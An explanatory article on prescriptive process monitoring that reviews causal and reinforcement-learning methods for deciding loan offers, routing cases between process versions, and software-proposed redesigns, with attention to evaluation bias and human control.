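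They tested the system on 3,074 past cases, each cut off at a random point. For each one, they found similar cases and compared those where the recommended step came next with those where it didn't. The average success rate was 74% when the step matched the recommendation and 63% when it didn't. De Leoni and colleagues call the recommendations "purely objective, and not biased" because they come from data instead of human judgement.

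But the company's professionals had decided which services each client would get, and the log also includes steps that clients took themselves to look for work. Good prospects and motivation may therefore have confounded the comparison, and the gap of 11 points could be much larger than the real effect of following the software's advice. The software's log of past customers is more complete and easier to check than the impressions UWV's staff relied on, but it also lacks counterfactual outcomes.

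### Hardly any other field tests

De Leoni and colleagues wanted to test their system on real clients, but the company refused because of the possible consequences for its business. They write that companies are "extremely reluctant" to run such experiments. A company that avoids them may adopt recommendations without knowing whether they help, or reject ones that do.

UWV's trial remains unusual. Kubrak and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of prescriptive monitoring and found that researchers had tested nearly all the methods on real or synthetic logs. They name only one attempt to test interventions in real life, the one at UWV. Kubrak updated the search in December 2024 for *Towards User-Centered Prescriptive Process Monitoring Systems* (2025), which has a revised list of 34 studies and again gives UWV as the example. In 2021, Dees and colleagues were planning a second experiment, using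 data to choose the interventions. They wanted to test several at once and drop the failures early, because a single round had taken months.

Some developers of new methods say that logs are not enough. *Prescriptive Process Monitoring for Cost-Aware Cycle Time Reduction* (2021) warns that its estimated effects may not match the true ones and calls for a rigorous A/B test before anyone uses its recommendations. Others use artificial data. *ProCause* (2025) uses a model to generate the missing counterfactual outcomes, so that researchers can score methods against them. *SimBank* (2025) simulates a bank's loan process, with the effect of every action set in advance. Such a simulator can show which algorithm comes closest to the best policy, but only for the effects its designers built in.

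The Dutch lender's logs are by far the most common test data in the field. *SimBank* notes that applicants who get several offers accept a loan more often, but that nobody has confirmed outside the logs that the extra offers cause this.

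## A bank's software decides when to make a second loan offer

UWV's model identified people who were likely to make a mistake, but nobody had estimated whom the email would help. In *Learning When to Treat Business Processes*, Dasht Bozorgi, Dumas and colleagues (2023) start by estimating whom an intervention would help. They use the Dutch lender's two logs to train software to decide when to make a second loan offer. After every event in an application, the software either sends the offer or waits, without a credit officer taking part. They tested the method only on stored applications and leave a case study for future work.

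### When an offer pays for itself

Let Y be 1 if the customer accepts a loan and 0 if not. Each applicant has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with a second offer and Y(0) without one. Averaged over applicants with the same recorded features x, the intervention effect is:

θ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

As in Shoush and Dumas's calculation, the offer pays if θ(x) × value of a loan > cost of the offer.

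Suppose a signed loan is worth 500 to the bank and an offer costs 30 to prepare. If the offer raises one applicant's chance of accepting from 40% to 52%, it brings in 0.12 × 500 = 60 on average, for a net gain of 30. If it raises a second applicant's chance from 5% to 6%, it brings in 5 on average, for a net loss of 25. Software that ranks applicants by their risk of refusal would flag the second applicant before the first.

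Researchers who estimate such effects sort people into four groups. "Persuadables" accept only with the second offer, "sure things" accept either way, "lost causes" refuse either way, and "do not disturbs" accept only without it. If the last group is empty, 100 applicants like the first one consist of 12 persuadables, 40 sure things and 48 lost causes. The bank can't tell which applicants belong to which group, because it never sees what each would have done if it had made the opposite decision about the second offer.

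### Estimating the effect with a causal forest

An ordinary decision tree uses a series of questions to sort past cases into groups with similar outcomes. A causal tree uses questions that separate cases where an intervention has a large effect from cases where it has a small one. Within each final group, it compares the acceptance rates of applicants who got a second offer and those who didn't. If 26 of 50 accepted with a second offer and 60 of 150 accepted without one, the estimated effect is 52% − 40%, or 12 percentage points.

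The patterns a tree finds can easily be due to chance. Causal trees therefore use "honest splitting", which forms the groups using one part of the data and measures the effect within them using another. A causal forest averages many such trees, each grown on a different random sample, and gives a lower and an upper bound for the effect, θₗ and θᵤ. The bounds matter because the estimates are often rough. In the group of 200 applicants above, the 95% range runs from about −4 to +28 points, so the offer might discourage customers or earn the bank 110 per applicant.

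These bounds only account for chance. They don't account for the possibility that officers gave second offers mainly to the keenest customers.

### Marking uncertain cases with conformal prediction

A separate model forecasts whether the customer will accept. Conformal prediction converts its probabilities into a set of outcomes that remain plausible. The analyst sets aside n finished cases that the model has not seen and gives each one a score:

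sᵢ = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred

A high score means the model was badly wrong. The analyst then chooses a tolerated error rate α, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ (the brackets mean rounding up) as the threshold q. For a new case, the set includes every outcome whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With 99 finished cases and an error rate of 10%, q is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.65. An outcome then stays in the set if the model gives it at least a 35% chance. An application with an 80% chance of acceptance gets a set with acceptance only, one with a 20% chance gets refusal only, and one with a 55% chance gets both. The method codes these sets as ρ = 1, 0 and 0.5. (With a lower threshold a set can also be empty, which counts as 0.5.)

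The codes are meant to stop the software from making offers in cases that would succeed without one or fail despite one. Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues call a set with a single outcome a "rigorous guarantee" that the case will end that way, but the method guarantees only that about 90% of sets will contain the true outcome, on average over many cases. A bank could meet that standard with sets that contain the true outcome for 95% of 900 employed applicants but only 45% of 100 self-employed ones. Sets with both outcomes can't be wrong, so the errors are all in the others. If half of all cases get both outcomes, as many as 20% of the single-outcome sets can be wrong.

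A set that contains only refusal doesn't show that a customer is a lost cause either. Most customers in the logs got one offer, so the model mainly learned how people respond to one offer. A customer whom a second offer would persuade can look almost certain to refuse before getting it.

The 90% coverage also depends on new cases resembling the ones set aside. Once the software sends offers to people officers used to leave alone, more of them may accept than expected from the old scores, and coverage may fall below 90%.

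### Learning when to wait

The rule of comparing effect with cost is not enough if the bank can also make the offer later, as Weytjens, Verbeke and De Weerdt (2023) explain in *Timing Process Interventions with Causal Inference and Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an offer today would add 30 to the bank's profit, while an offer next week, once the file is complete, would add 50. In the past, officers who waited made the later offer only half the time, so the average gain from waiting in the log is 25. A model trained on the log compares 30 with 25 and recommends acting today. It should compare 30 with 50, because the bank can always make the later offer.

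Reinforcement learning can discover this by trying both, but experimenting on customers costs money. Weytjens and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with causal models on two small artificial processes where they could calculate the perfect policy. Causal models trained on 10,000 stored cases achieved 92% and 91% of the best possible improvement, while reinforcement learning that could experiment freely achieved 98% on both.

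Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues use offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data. They first build an artificial environment with RealCause, a generative model that produces new data resembling the data it learned from. From an application's history up to a given event, RealCause estimates the probability of acceptance with and without a second offer. The researchers draw at random from these two probabilities to simulate both outcomes at every stage of every application, including the outcome of the choice the bank did not make.

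The learning software works through the applications one at a time. After each event, it receives four numbers (θₗ, θᵤ, ρ and the number of events so far), chooses to send the offer or wait, and gets a reward that depends on the two generated outcomes.

The rewards are not the same as the bank's profit. With the prices in the paper, where a loan is worth 50 and an offer costs 25, they compare like this:

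| Group | Profit with offer | Profit without | Reward for offer | Reward for no offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadable | 25 | 0 | 25 | −50 |
| Sure thing | 25 | 50 | −25 | 50 |
| Lost cause | −25 | 0 | −25 | 0 |
| Do not disturb | −25 | 50 | −75 | 50 |

Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues added penalties in three places because the software learned poorly from profit alone, but the penalties also change which policy is best. If a loan is worth 500 and an offer costs 30, making offers to all 100 applicants whose chance of accepting rises from 40% to 52% would raise the bank's profit by 3,000. The reward formula, however, gives 3,000 points for making those offers and 14,000 for making none, mostly for leaving the 40 sure things alone. Software that can't tell the groups apart would therefore learn to make no offers.

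The rewards can also favour an offer that loses the bank money. At the paper's prices, this happens with an offer that raises acceptance from 10% to 45%, which costs the bank 7.50 more than it brings in. These calculations treat each application as a single decision, so the error may be larger or smaller when the software decides after every event. Someone who only checked whether the software was maximising its reward would miss the error.

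### Results on the lender's logs

Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues trained the forecasting and causal models on the first half of each log and the reinforcement learner on the second half. They compared their method with an earlier one by Metzger and colleagues, which uses a forecast of the outcome and the forecast's reliability instead of an estimate of the offer's effect. They measured the net gain of each case as Y(t) × 50 − t × 25, where t is 1 if the software makes the offer and 0 if not.

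The software with effect estimates earned more on both logs. Conformal prediction helped it learn faster. Without conformal prediction, the average net gain was negative for the first few hundred cases. The earlier method gave unstable results on the 2017 log and lost money on the much smaller 2012 log.

This is good evidence that effect estimates are more useful than forecasts within the artificial environment, but weak evidence that the offers would be profitable. At these prices, an offer has to raise the chance of acceptance by more than 50 percentage points to break even. The measure also counts a gain of 50 for every signed loan, including loans to customers who would have signed anyway and never got a second offer. A bank that never made second offers would therefore also have a positive net gain, but the paper does not compare the software with that policy.

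### Four assumptions and how banks work

The effect estimates are only valid under four assumptions.

Positivity requires that every kind of applicant has some chance of getting the offer and some chance of not getting it, that is, P(T = t | X = x) > 0, where T records whether the applicant got the offer and X describes the applicant. Banks have rules that violate this. If officers never make a second offer while documents are missing, analysts can't learn from the log what such an offer would do. They can look for these gaps, but the software will also create new ones. If it always sends offers to one kind of applicant and never to another, analysts can't tell from later logs whether it was right.

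Ignorability means that among applicants with the same recorded features, who gets an offer is unrelated to how they would respond with or without one: Y(1), Y(0) ⊥ T | X. This is probably the least realistic of the four assumptions. An officer may make a second offer because the customer has just said on the phone that they would accept a slightly lower rate. If the log records the call but not what the customer said, the model will attribute to the offer a success that was already likely. Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues acknowledge that causal models reduce this bias but can't eliminate it when confounders are missing.

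Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome of the action taken: Y = Y(t) if T = t. This is useful only if "a second offer" means roughly the same thing each time. Real offers differ in amount, interest rate and term, but T records only whether an offer was made. An effect that officers achieved with offers tailored to each customer may not carry over to standard offers from software.

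No interference means that an offer to one applicant doesn't change another's outcome. But officers have limited time, so preparing an offer for applicant A can delay applicant B. Customers might also learn that holding out brings better terms, and some sure things would then start to wait. *Towards Causal Resource Reallocation In Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (Linkohr, Bourguiba and Liessmann, 2026) addresses the staffing side of this problem with a system that estimates the effect of moving resources between cases. It reports promising first results on IT service data from a medical technology company.

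### Scoring a policy on outcomes nobody observed

Even a bank that accepts all four assumptions must still test whether the finished policy works well. The log doesn't contain the outcome of the software's choice when that choice differs from the officer's. Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues supply these missing outcomes from RealCause, the same model that supplied the outcomes for training.

They checked its realism with seven statistical tests, none of which distinguished the generated outcomes from the real ones. The lowest p-value was 0.088 for the 2012 log and 0.359 for the 2017 log. But no test can compare a generated counterfactual outcome with a real one, so a model could pass all seven and still be completely wrong about what would have happened if the customers who got no second offer had received one.

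*SimBank* measures how misleading such scores can be. In its simulated bank, software decides when to contact headquarters about a loan application. Contacting headquarters costs money, which is wasted if the application is later cancelled, but late contact causes delays. De Moor and colleagues, who wrote the simulator, compared the true profit of every policy with RealCause's estimate. The gains below are relative to the profit of the bank's usual policy and are averaged over five runs.

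| Source of the training data | Policy | True gain | Gain estimated by RealCause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random decisions | Random | −23.5% | −23.0% |
| Random decisions | Causal model | 69.1% | 61.9% |
| 99.9% the bank's usual decisions | Random | −23.5% | 9.1% |
| 99.9% the bank's usual decisions | Causal model | 5.3% | −0.8% |
| 99.9% the bank's usual decisions | Causal model trained with RealCause | 19.8% | 224.9% |

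With data from random decisions, the estimates were slightly too low but ranked the policies correctly. With data from the bank's usual decisions, RealCause's estimates put a random policy above the causal model. They also overstated the performance of the policy trained on RealCause's own outcomes by a factor of eleven. *SimBank* notes that Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues also used RealCause both to generate training outcomes and to evaluate the policy. They used a reinforcement learner, however, so their results may not be inflated to the same degree.

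The true gain averaged 19.8% across runs, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, and the estimated gain averaged 224.9%, with a standard deviation of 455 points. Neither average is reliable with this much variation. The variation is also a problem for a bank, which has one log and so gets only one estimate.

In the same simulator, with 100,000 training cases, the causal model performed about as well when only 5% of the decisions were random as when all of them were. Its performance generally fell only when the share dropped below 5%.

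*ProCause* tries to improve the scoring by replacing RealCause's single type of neural network with three types of model and their average, and by adding versions that take the order of events into account. De Moor and colleagues had these models score seven policies for each of two decisions in the simulated bank. The share of the bank's usual decisions in the training data ranged from 75% to 99.9%. The average of the three models was the most dependable overall. Profit estimates became less accurate as the share of usual decisions rose, but the policy rankings showed no such trend.

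Kendall's τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2) measures how well the models ranked the policies, where n is the number of policies, C the number of pairs in the right order and D the number in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. The models ranked policies for setting the interest rate fairly well. Their rankings agreed only weakly with the true order for policies on when to contact headquarters, which is a timing decision, like when to make a second loan offer.

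De Moor and colleagues also checked two versions of the averaged model against the lender's real logs. One version uses the order of events and the other doesn't. They conclude that the model's data are realistic because, for each test, at least one version passed. But a bank has to pick one version, and neither passed every test for the 2017 log. They acknowledge that nobody can know how accurate such a model is on a real process.

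### Several decisions in the same case

A bank makes more than one choice per application, and each can change the value of the next. De Moor, Weytjens and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, handle such sequences by working backwards from the last decision, K. They first estimate the expected result y of each possible action a, given the case so far, σ, and then take the best:

Q_K(σ_K, a) = E[y | σ_K, a] and V_K(σ_K) = maxₐ Q_K(σ_K, a)

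For each earlier decision k, they estimate the result of an action on the assumption that the software will choose well from then on:

Q_k(σ_k, a) = E[V_{k+1}(σ_{k+1}) | σ_k, a] and V_k(σ_k) = maxₐ Q_k(σ_k, a)

In the example with the incomplete file, the best choice next week is to make the offer, so V is 50. Waiting today is therefore worth 50, while acting now is worth 30. The causal models are trained directly on the log, so the method doesn't need generated outcomes.

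De Moor and colleagues tested working backwards on two linked decisions in the earlier simulator, about the procedure and the interest rate. They also built a second simulator from the Dutch lender's 2017 log, in which software chooses up to six times whether to call a customer about missing documents or wait. Working backwards beat optimising each decision separately in nearly every setting, and its advantage grew with the number of decisions. The main exception was when there were only 1,000 training cases and 99% of them followed the bank's usual policy. With more decisions, the method also fell further short of the best possible result, because errors in the estimates for later decisions carry over into the earlier ones.

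One method builds a simplified model of the process and then applies reinforcement learning to that model. It performed worst in the earlier simulator, even worse than treating the decisions separately. This is evidence against learning in artificial environments in general, though that method's environment is much cruder than RealCause.

### When the log lacks the reason for a decision

In both simulators, the bank bases its decisions only on facts that are also in the log. Real officers also use facts that the log leaves out. *JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) simulates a million loans at a lender that collects overdue debts by text message, app, phone or home visit. In half of the main runs, staff contact borrowers more if they have payment difficulties that the log doesn't show. Home visits therefore go disproportionately to people who are unlikely to pay, which makes the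 visits look less effective than they are.

Estimates from the log undervalued a policy of home visits by about a fifth. A standard method's 90% intervals contained the true value in only 2 of 20 runs, compared with 17 or 18 when the hidden difficulties did not influence who got a visit. Several methods gave estimates within a dollar of each other, but all were wrong by more than fifty dollars. More flexible machine-learning models made about the same error. Averaging several models, as *ProCause* does, would not correct it, because they all lack the same information.

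The error also led to bad choices. Home visits brought in the most cash of the four policies in every run, before deducting the cost of the visits. The standard method picked home visits in 19 of 40 runs when the hidden difficulties did not influence decisions, but in only 1 of 40 when they did.

Prado and colleagues also had the lender make 8% of eligible decisions at random and based separate estimates on those decisions alone. The large error disappeared, but the intervals were about three times as wide, and the better version of this method still found the best policy in only 13 of 40 runs. The estimates were imprecise because repayments were rare and the random decisions were spread over 44 combinations of contact and discount, so only about 1,400 of 59,000 matched any one policy. A bank has a much easier task if it randomises a single yes-or-no offer that about 40% of customers accept.

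Companies with far more data than the Dutch lender face the same problem. In *Next Best Action*, Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues (2026) used 68 weeks of data from the ride-hailing company Lyft to decide which customers should get coupons. They estimate that their policy, which moves coupons from loyal customers to new and lapsed ones, would increase the long-term value of customers by 19% over the existing policy. To correct for how Lyft chose who got coupons in the past, they give more weight to customers who got a coupon when they were unlikely to, or didn't get one when they were likely to. They use this correction both to train the policy and to evaluate it on later weeks, so a confounder missing from the data could bias the training and the evaluation in the same direction. They suggest a live A/B test as the next step.

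### Running the policy without supervision

There is little reason to have an officer approve each second loan offer. An unnecessary offer costs the bank 30 in the example and does the customer no obvious harm. The officer would also have little information to judge by, since the software bases its decision on four numbers. Kubrak and colleagues found in 2021 that prescriptive methods did not account for the need to interact with human decision makers, and that nobody had worked on explaining the methods' policies. An officer who remembers what the customer said on the phone could improve some decisions, but it would be cheaper for the bank to record the remark and let the model use it.

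The policy could lose a little money on each of thousands of applications, and analysis of the old log would not reliably reveal this. The bank would need to test the policy on new applications, as UWV did with its email. Suppose the software selects customers who would accept 40% of the time without a second offer and 52% of the time with one. For an 80% chance of distinguishing this 12-point increase from the 6 points needed to break even, the bank would have to randomly assign about 1,100 selected applications to receive a second offer and another 1,100 to receive none. The Dutch lender received around 600 applications a week in 2016, so the test would take about a month if the software selected most of them, and longer if it selected fewer.

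One test is not enough if the bank keeps using the policy. Weytjens and colleagues warn of a feedback loop, in which the software's decisions gradually make new cases unlike those it learned from. Retraining on the new cases helps, but they are biased by the software's choices instead of the officers'. Continuing to decide a small share of cases at random would counteract this bias and give managers a permanent control group, so they could supervise the policy without looking at individual applications.

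With the Lyft method, managers can also cap spending and set minimum shares for each group of customers in advance. The method calculates how much each limit reduces long-term value. If there is no evidence that customers of a certain type will occur under the policy, the method gives them no coupon.

None of this helps if the software has the wrong goal. Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues count a case as a success when the customer accepts the loan, whether or not he repays it, and the simulated bank in *SimBank* leaves out defaults for simplicity. If a second offer persuaded a hesitant customer to take a loan he couldn't afford, it would still raise the net gain that Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues measure and the profit in *SimBank*. The bank would find out only when he stopped paying, perhaps years after the software had learned to make more offers like that.

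## A process tests new versions of itself on live cases

A bank that wants to know whether its second loan offers are profitable has to run a trial on new applications, and someone then has to read the result and act on it. *Business Process Improvement with the AB-BPM Methodology* (Satyal, Weber and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that gives both jobs to software. The software runs two versions of a whole process side by side, assigns each new case to one of them, and gradually sends more cases to the version with the better results. People still design the new version and choose the measure of success, but the software decides which version to keep. This is a decision about redesign, two levels above deciding whether one applicant gets an offer.

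Satyal's *Business Process Improvement with Performance-Based Sequential Experiments (Extended Abstract)* describes two safer tests that can be run before a live trial. A simulation estimates the new version's performance from the old version's log. It exposes no customers to the new version, but it relies on assumptions about how they would behave. Shadow testing copies a real request and runs the copy through the new version without the customer seeing it, which is more realistic but can slow the old version down. Neither test can show how customers respond to the new version, so the live trial remains necessary.

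### How the router chooses

Satyal and colleagues treat the choice between versions as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who plays only the machine that has paid best so far may miss a better one, but trying the others costs money. Here the versions are the machines, and the payout is a reward calculated from each finished case.

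Their algorithm, LTAvgR (long-term average router), adapts one that websites have used to choose news articles for readers. For each version a and each new case with features x, it computes a score:

score(a) = θ̂ₐᵀx + α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

The first term is the predicted reward, computed with weights θ̂ₐ learned from the version's finished cases. The second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix Aₐ records which kinds of case the version has handled, so the bonus is large for unfamiliar kinds, and α sets how much weight the router gives to trying them. If the router has no information about the cases, the score is roughly the version's average reward plus α/√(n + 1), where n is the number of finished cases.

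The router sends each case to the version with the higher score, except during a warm-up phase, when it sometimes picks at random. The chance of a random pick shrinks as cases come in. With the setting used in most of the experiments, and assuming the usual exponential decay, it is about 51% at the hundredth case and 4% at the five-hundredth, where the warm-up ends. After that, the router uses only the scores, and it stops collecting results once the last warm-up case has finished.

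When the measure is duration, Satyal and colleagues sort the old version's past cases into 20 equally large classes by duration and reward a new case according to where it falls among them. If they used the number of days directly, a single case that lasted three years could outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. A new case that is faster than all the past cases earns a reward of 1, and each slower class earns 0.1 less. Within the slowest class the reward falls from −1 to −5, and it stays at −5 for anything slower.

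### Forty applications

Suppose a lender has sent 20 applications to each version. The old version performs as usual, with one application in each of the 20 classes and a reward of −3 for the slowest. The new version handles 16 applications quickly, for a reward of 0.5 each, but four get stuck and will eventually earn −4 each. When application 41 arrives, the slow applications are still open.

| | Old version | New version |
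|---|---|---|
| Applications started | 20 | 20 |
| Finished when application 41 arrives | 15 | 16 |
| Average reward at that point | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Average reward once all have finished | −0.15 | −0.40 |

With α = 0.2, the old version scores 0.25 and the new one 0.55, so the router picks the new version when it goes by score. At this stage it still picks at random in about three quarters of cases, so the new version gets about 62% of the next applications. Later the stuck applications finish, and the old version scores higher.

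The final ranking also depends on the penalty someone chose for the slowest class. If the reward there fell only to −2 instead of −5, the new version would win, with an average of 0.05 against −0.075. Whoever set the penalty decided, perhaps without noticing, whether four stuck applicants matter more than sixteen quick ones, which depends on the lender's goals.

### Two rounds in which a coin would have done better

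Satyal and colleagues tested the router on three processes, replaying or generating cases at one day per second. In the first, people apply for a helicopter pilot's licence. The old version schedules each examination separately, and the new one schedules them all at the start. The router settled on the new version after about 200 applicants and sent it 899 of the 1,000 applicants. The median cost fell from 1,965 to 1,625. Satisfaction rose among both successful and rejected applicants, but a formula calculated the scores from cost, duration and outcome.

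The second test used three groups of applications from the Dutch lender's 2017 log as the versions. The router correctly found the faster group in each comparison. But one group consisted of applications with a fraud check, so the groups differed in the kind of application as well as in the steps. The test is a fair one for the router, but it doesn't show how the lender should handle loans.

The third test used building permits from five Dutch municipalities, which typically took about six weeks and at most more than three years. Satyal and colleagues ran a tournament in which the winner of each round was tested against the next municipality's version of the process.

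| Round | Warm-up cases sent to the faster version | Its average duration | Warm-up cases sent to the slower version | Its average duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 423 | 51.8 days | 559 | 55.3 days |
| 2 | 575 | 35.8 days | 440 | 52.1 days |
| 3 | 263 | 29.3 days | 729 | 49.9 days |
| 4 | 735 | 36.6 days | 261 | 38.3 days |

In all four rounds, the router eventually chose the faster version. A bandit is meant to expose fewer people to the worse version during the trial than a fifty-fifty split would, but in rounds 1 and 3 it exposed more. In round 3, an even split would have sent about 230 fewer applicants through the slower version, which took 20 days longer on average. The likely cause is that results arrived late. In round 1, the router favoured the slower version from about the 280th case to the 811th, and switched only as the long cases finished.

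A person watching only the averages would have made the same mistake, but someone who knew that a quarter of the new version's permits were still open after two months could have waited. The router could also wait if its designers made it count each open case as taking at least as long as it has already been open. As a related remedy, Satyal and colleagues suggest using measures that become available before a case ends.

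None of these tests involved a real customer or employee, which Satyal and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They also point out that people may react to a new version simply because it is new.

### A faster loan that customers distrusted

Satyal and colleagues tell an anecdote about an unnamed leading European bank that cut its loan approval time from a week to a few hours. Customer satisfaction fell steeply. Rejected applicants suspected that the bank had turned them down without good reason, and successful ones asked whether it had checked their applications properly. A router with duration as its reward would have moved every customer to the fast version and scored the change as an improvement.

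Adding satisfaction to the reward helps only if customers give scores, and they may answer a survey weeks after the case has closed, or never. LTAvgR can't correct a reward afterwards, so Satyal developed a second algorithm, ProcessBandit, which uses a stand-in value for a missing score and replaces it if the real one comes in. Someone has to choose the stand-in value, and the simulated test counted customers who gave no score as fully satisfied. This assumption would hide the dissatisfaction of any customer who was annoyed enough to leave without answering.

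### Employees notice the experiment

Employees who process loans or permits will notice when a test changes their usual steps, whereas website visitors rarely know they are part of one. For *Business process improvement with AB testing and reinforcement learning*, Kurz, Kampik and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners, nearly all from one large software company, about AB-BPM. One warned that staff might speed up cases in the version they like and slow down those in the version they dislike. Another expected people to "exchange emails instead of following the steps" in the software. The router would then be comparing the versions as employees used them, which may differ from what the designers intended. If the new version lost, its log might not show whether the design was bad or nobody had followed it.

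A different error arises when conditions change during the trial and the router also changes each version's share of cases. This weakens the protection of running both versions at once, which is supposed to make the comparison fair by exposing them to the same season and workload. Suppose two versions are equally good. In a quiet month, each version gets 50 cases, and each case takes 10 days. In a busy month, the router sends 10 cases to A and 90 to B, and each takes 20 days. The overall averages are 11.7 days for A and 16.4 for B, so B looks almost five days slower only because a larger share of its cases came from the busy month. Comparing the versions within each month would remove the difference.

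After the trial, LTAvgR stops collecting results, so it will keep using the winning version even if a new law, a new kind of customer or a shortage of staff later makes the other version better. One of the practitioners wanted a router that never stops learning. Such a router would have to keep sending some cases to the version with worse results so far, so some customers would always get worse service.

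### Practitioners want to be able to stop a trial

Kurz and colleagues published a first round of this research, with ten experts, in 2023. One of its main findings was that such experiments need human control. In the larger study, many practitioners warned against relying only on the algorithm's interpretation of the data. One pointed out that models of this kind always simplify reality, so trusting them completely can lead to mistakes. Another asked when a failing trial should stop and what would then happen to the people in it.

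The practitioners gave these opinions after a presentation of five to ten minutes, not after using the method. Kurz and colleagues acknowledge that relying mostly on one employer may limit the results, and that the interviews don't measure which concerns matter most. Weber, a co-author of the study, also co-invented AB-BPM.

Managers still have a good reason to want a stop function, because LTAvgR reacts only to rewards. A manager may know something the rewards don't measure, such as a wave of complaints, and can't act on it without a way to stop the trial.

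The human-controlled extension of AB-BPM that Kurz and colleagues discuss has a function that sends all future cases to one version. It also divides the trial into batches, so that an expert can change the proposed split before the next batch starts. Both features let people supervise the policy without approving individual cases. But a case stays in the version where it began. If ten applications a day enter a faulty version and each takes 50 days, about 500 are under way when somebody stops the trial, and what to do with them is a separate decision.

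The practitioners also wanted to set limits before the trial. They asked for ways to define conditions that must always hold, exclude certain customers, and see how many people and how much money a test would affect. Such limits could work without human supervision, provided that someone has chosen the right ones.

### People also choose bad versions

People have a poor record in making the same decisions. Satyal and colleagues cite research in which 75% of the business improvement ideas people had chosen brought no improvement, with about half of all the ideas having no effect and about a quarter doing harm. The figure comes from a 2005 business book that promotes a testing method, so its author had an interest in showing that untested ideas fail. But Satyal and colleagues also cite a study of Microsoft's website, which found that only a third of the ideas helped. The UWV employees' mistaken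 expectation that their email would reduce overpayments was therefore not unusual.

This is a strong argument against letting managers introduce a new version because they believe in it. It gives less support to letting a router make the final choice, because a manager could also run a trial with a fixed split and read the result. The router and the manager differ most clearly when a new version has no effect. LTAvgR cannot conclude that two versions are equally good, so it picks the one with the higher score. If 50 out of 100 ideas do nothing, it will adopt roughly 25 of them by chance, and each time the staff must learn new steps for no benefit. A manager, or a rule that requires a minimum gain, would keep the old version in these cases.

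### Software that designs the new version

In AB-BPM, people still supply the new versions, but newer software can propose them too. *Data-Driven Heuristic-Guided Business Process Redesign* (Sai, Winter and Dijkman, 2026) starts from seven well-known ways to improve a process, such as removing a step, running two steps in parallel or no longer collecting work in batches. Software uses fixed rules to search the event log for places where one of these might apply. A language model, GPT-5.5, then accepts or rejects each candidate and combines the accepted ones into a plan, which a program follows to edit the process model.

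Sai and colleagues tested the decisions on 17 invented processes containing 14 correct changes. The rules found 12 correct changes and 22 wrong ones. The language model kept all 12 correct changes and rejected 10 of the wrong ones, so half of the changes it accepted were correct. After planning, 10 correct and 11 wrong changes remained. The test was harder than real work in one respect, because the steps were named with single letters, which gave the model nothing to reason from. On the Dutch lender's 2017 log, where the steps have real names, the model rejected all four candidates of one type that had caused many of the errors. On the 2012 log, however, it accepted one candidate of that type, which stayed in the plan.

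In simulations based on these two logs, the redesigns cut the average duration by 8.7% for 2012 and 61.5% for 2017. Most of the 2017 reduction comes from removing the waits that arise when staff process applications in batches. The basic simulation did not contain these waits, so Sai and colleagues added them, using average intervals from the log, and the redesign then removed them. The simulation also omits the pauses of several days that occur in the real process. The simulated average for 2017 falls by about 15 hours, from 24 to 9, but real applications often take weeks.

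The 2012 redesign removes the step in which employees call customers back about their offers. The simulation can measure the time saved but not quality, so it doesn't show whether fewer customers would sign without the call. The same gap in the log made it hard to say whether follow-up calls or second offers help. A live trial could show the effect of removing the call if it measured signed loans rather than duration.

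The log also doesn't contain compliance rules, so the language model has to guess them from the names of the steps. A fraud check that the law requires for certain customers could look redundant in the log, because most cases skip it and the rest wait for it much longer than it takes to carry out. Sai and colleagues therefore require an expert to review the changes before anyone uses them.

Other recent work also keeps people in the redesign. *AI-Decision Checkpoints for AI-Augmented Business Process Management* (2026) requires a justified decision on each candidate after comparing it with designs that contain no AI. The comparison includes side effects, such as a bottleneck moving elsewhere. In *Automated Business Process Simulation Studies*, Khraiwesh and Pufahl (2025) ask where people should guide the simulations themselves. Companies still make little use of these simulations because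 of accuracy problems.

One practitioner whom Kurz and colleagues interviewed suggested having AI generate new versions and the router evaluate them. The router would catch many of the wrong changes, those that make cases slower or more expensive soon enough to be detected during the trial. It would be least useful when a new version removes a necessary check. Cases without a fraud check finish sooner, so the new version would perform better from the first day and still be ahead once the slow cases had finished. The bank could include fraud losses in the reward, but a fraudulent loan may take months to come to light, and by then the router may have closed the trial and sent every applicant to the version without the check.

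## Car loans and house purchases priced by algorithm

AB-BPM's router has chosen between versions of a process only in replayed and simulated cases, but two US companies have let software set prices for thousands of real customers. A car lender had software price half of its loan applications and staff price the other half, and the loans priced by software earned more. Zillow, an online property company, bought houses at prices that depended on a forecast, and closed its house-buying business in 2021 after losing hundreds of millions of dollars.

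### Two million applications, assigned at random

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) reports that about 90% of US car loans go through the dealer. The dealer sends the buyer's application to several lenders, and interested lenders bid for the loan. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studied a large lender that introduced software in 2013 to make the whole decision in place of an underwriter. Each application went at random to either the software or a person. During the experiment, the lender received about 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships and made about 140,000 loans.

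The software was simple. It used a regression equation to estimate an applicant's risk of default from facts such as credit score and income. Underwriters instead followed guidelines that sorted applicants into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate.

For every $10,000 the lender invested, the underwriters' loans earned about $2,640 in today's money and the software's loans earned about $2,910. The software's interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher on average, yet about 21.9% of its loans ended in default, compared with 23.5% of the underwriters' loans. Higher rates normally make default more likely, so the software was probably better at assessing risk.

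Many of the loans were still running when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues had to estimate what they would earn. But the software's advantage was 2.5 points among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed, which means the estimates can't explain the result.

The advantage varied a great deal between loans, as slides that Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021 show:

| Loans compared | Software's extra profit, in percentage points |
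|---|---|
| Low credit score and high debt relative to income | 4.2 |
| All other borrowers | 1.8 |
| Loan just below 125% of the car's value | 7.5 |
| Other loans near that threshold | 2.3 |

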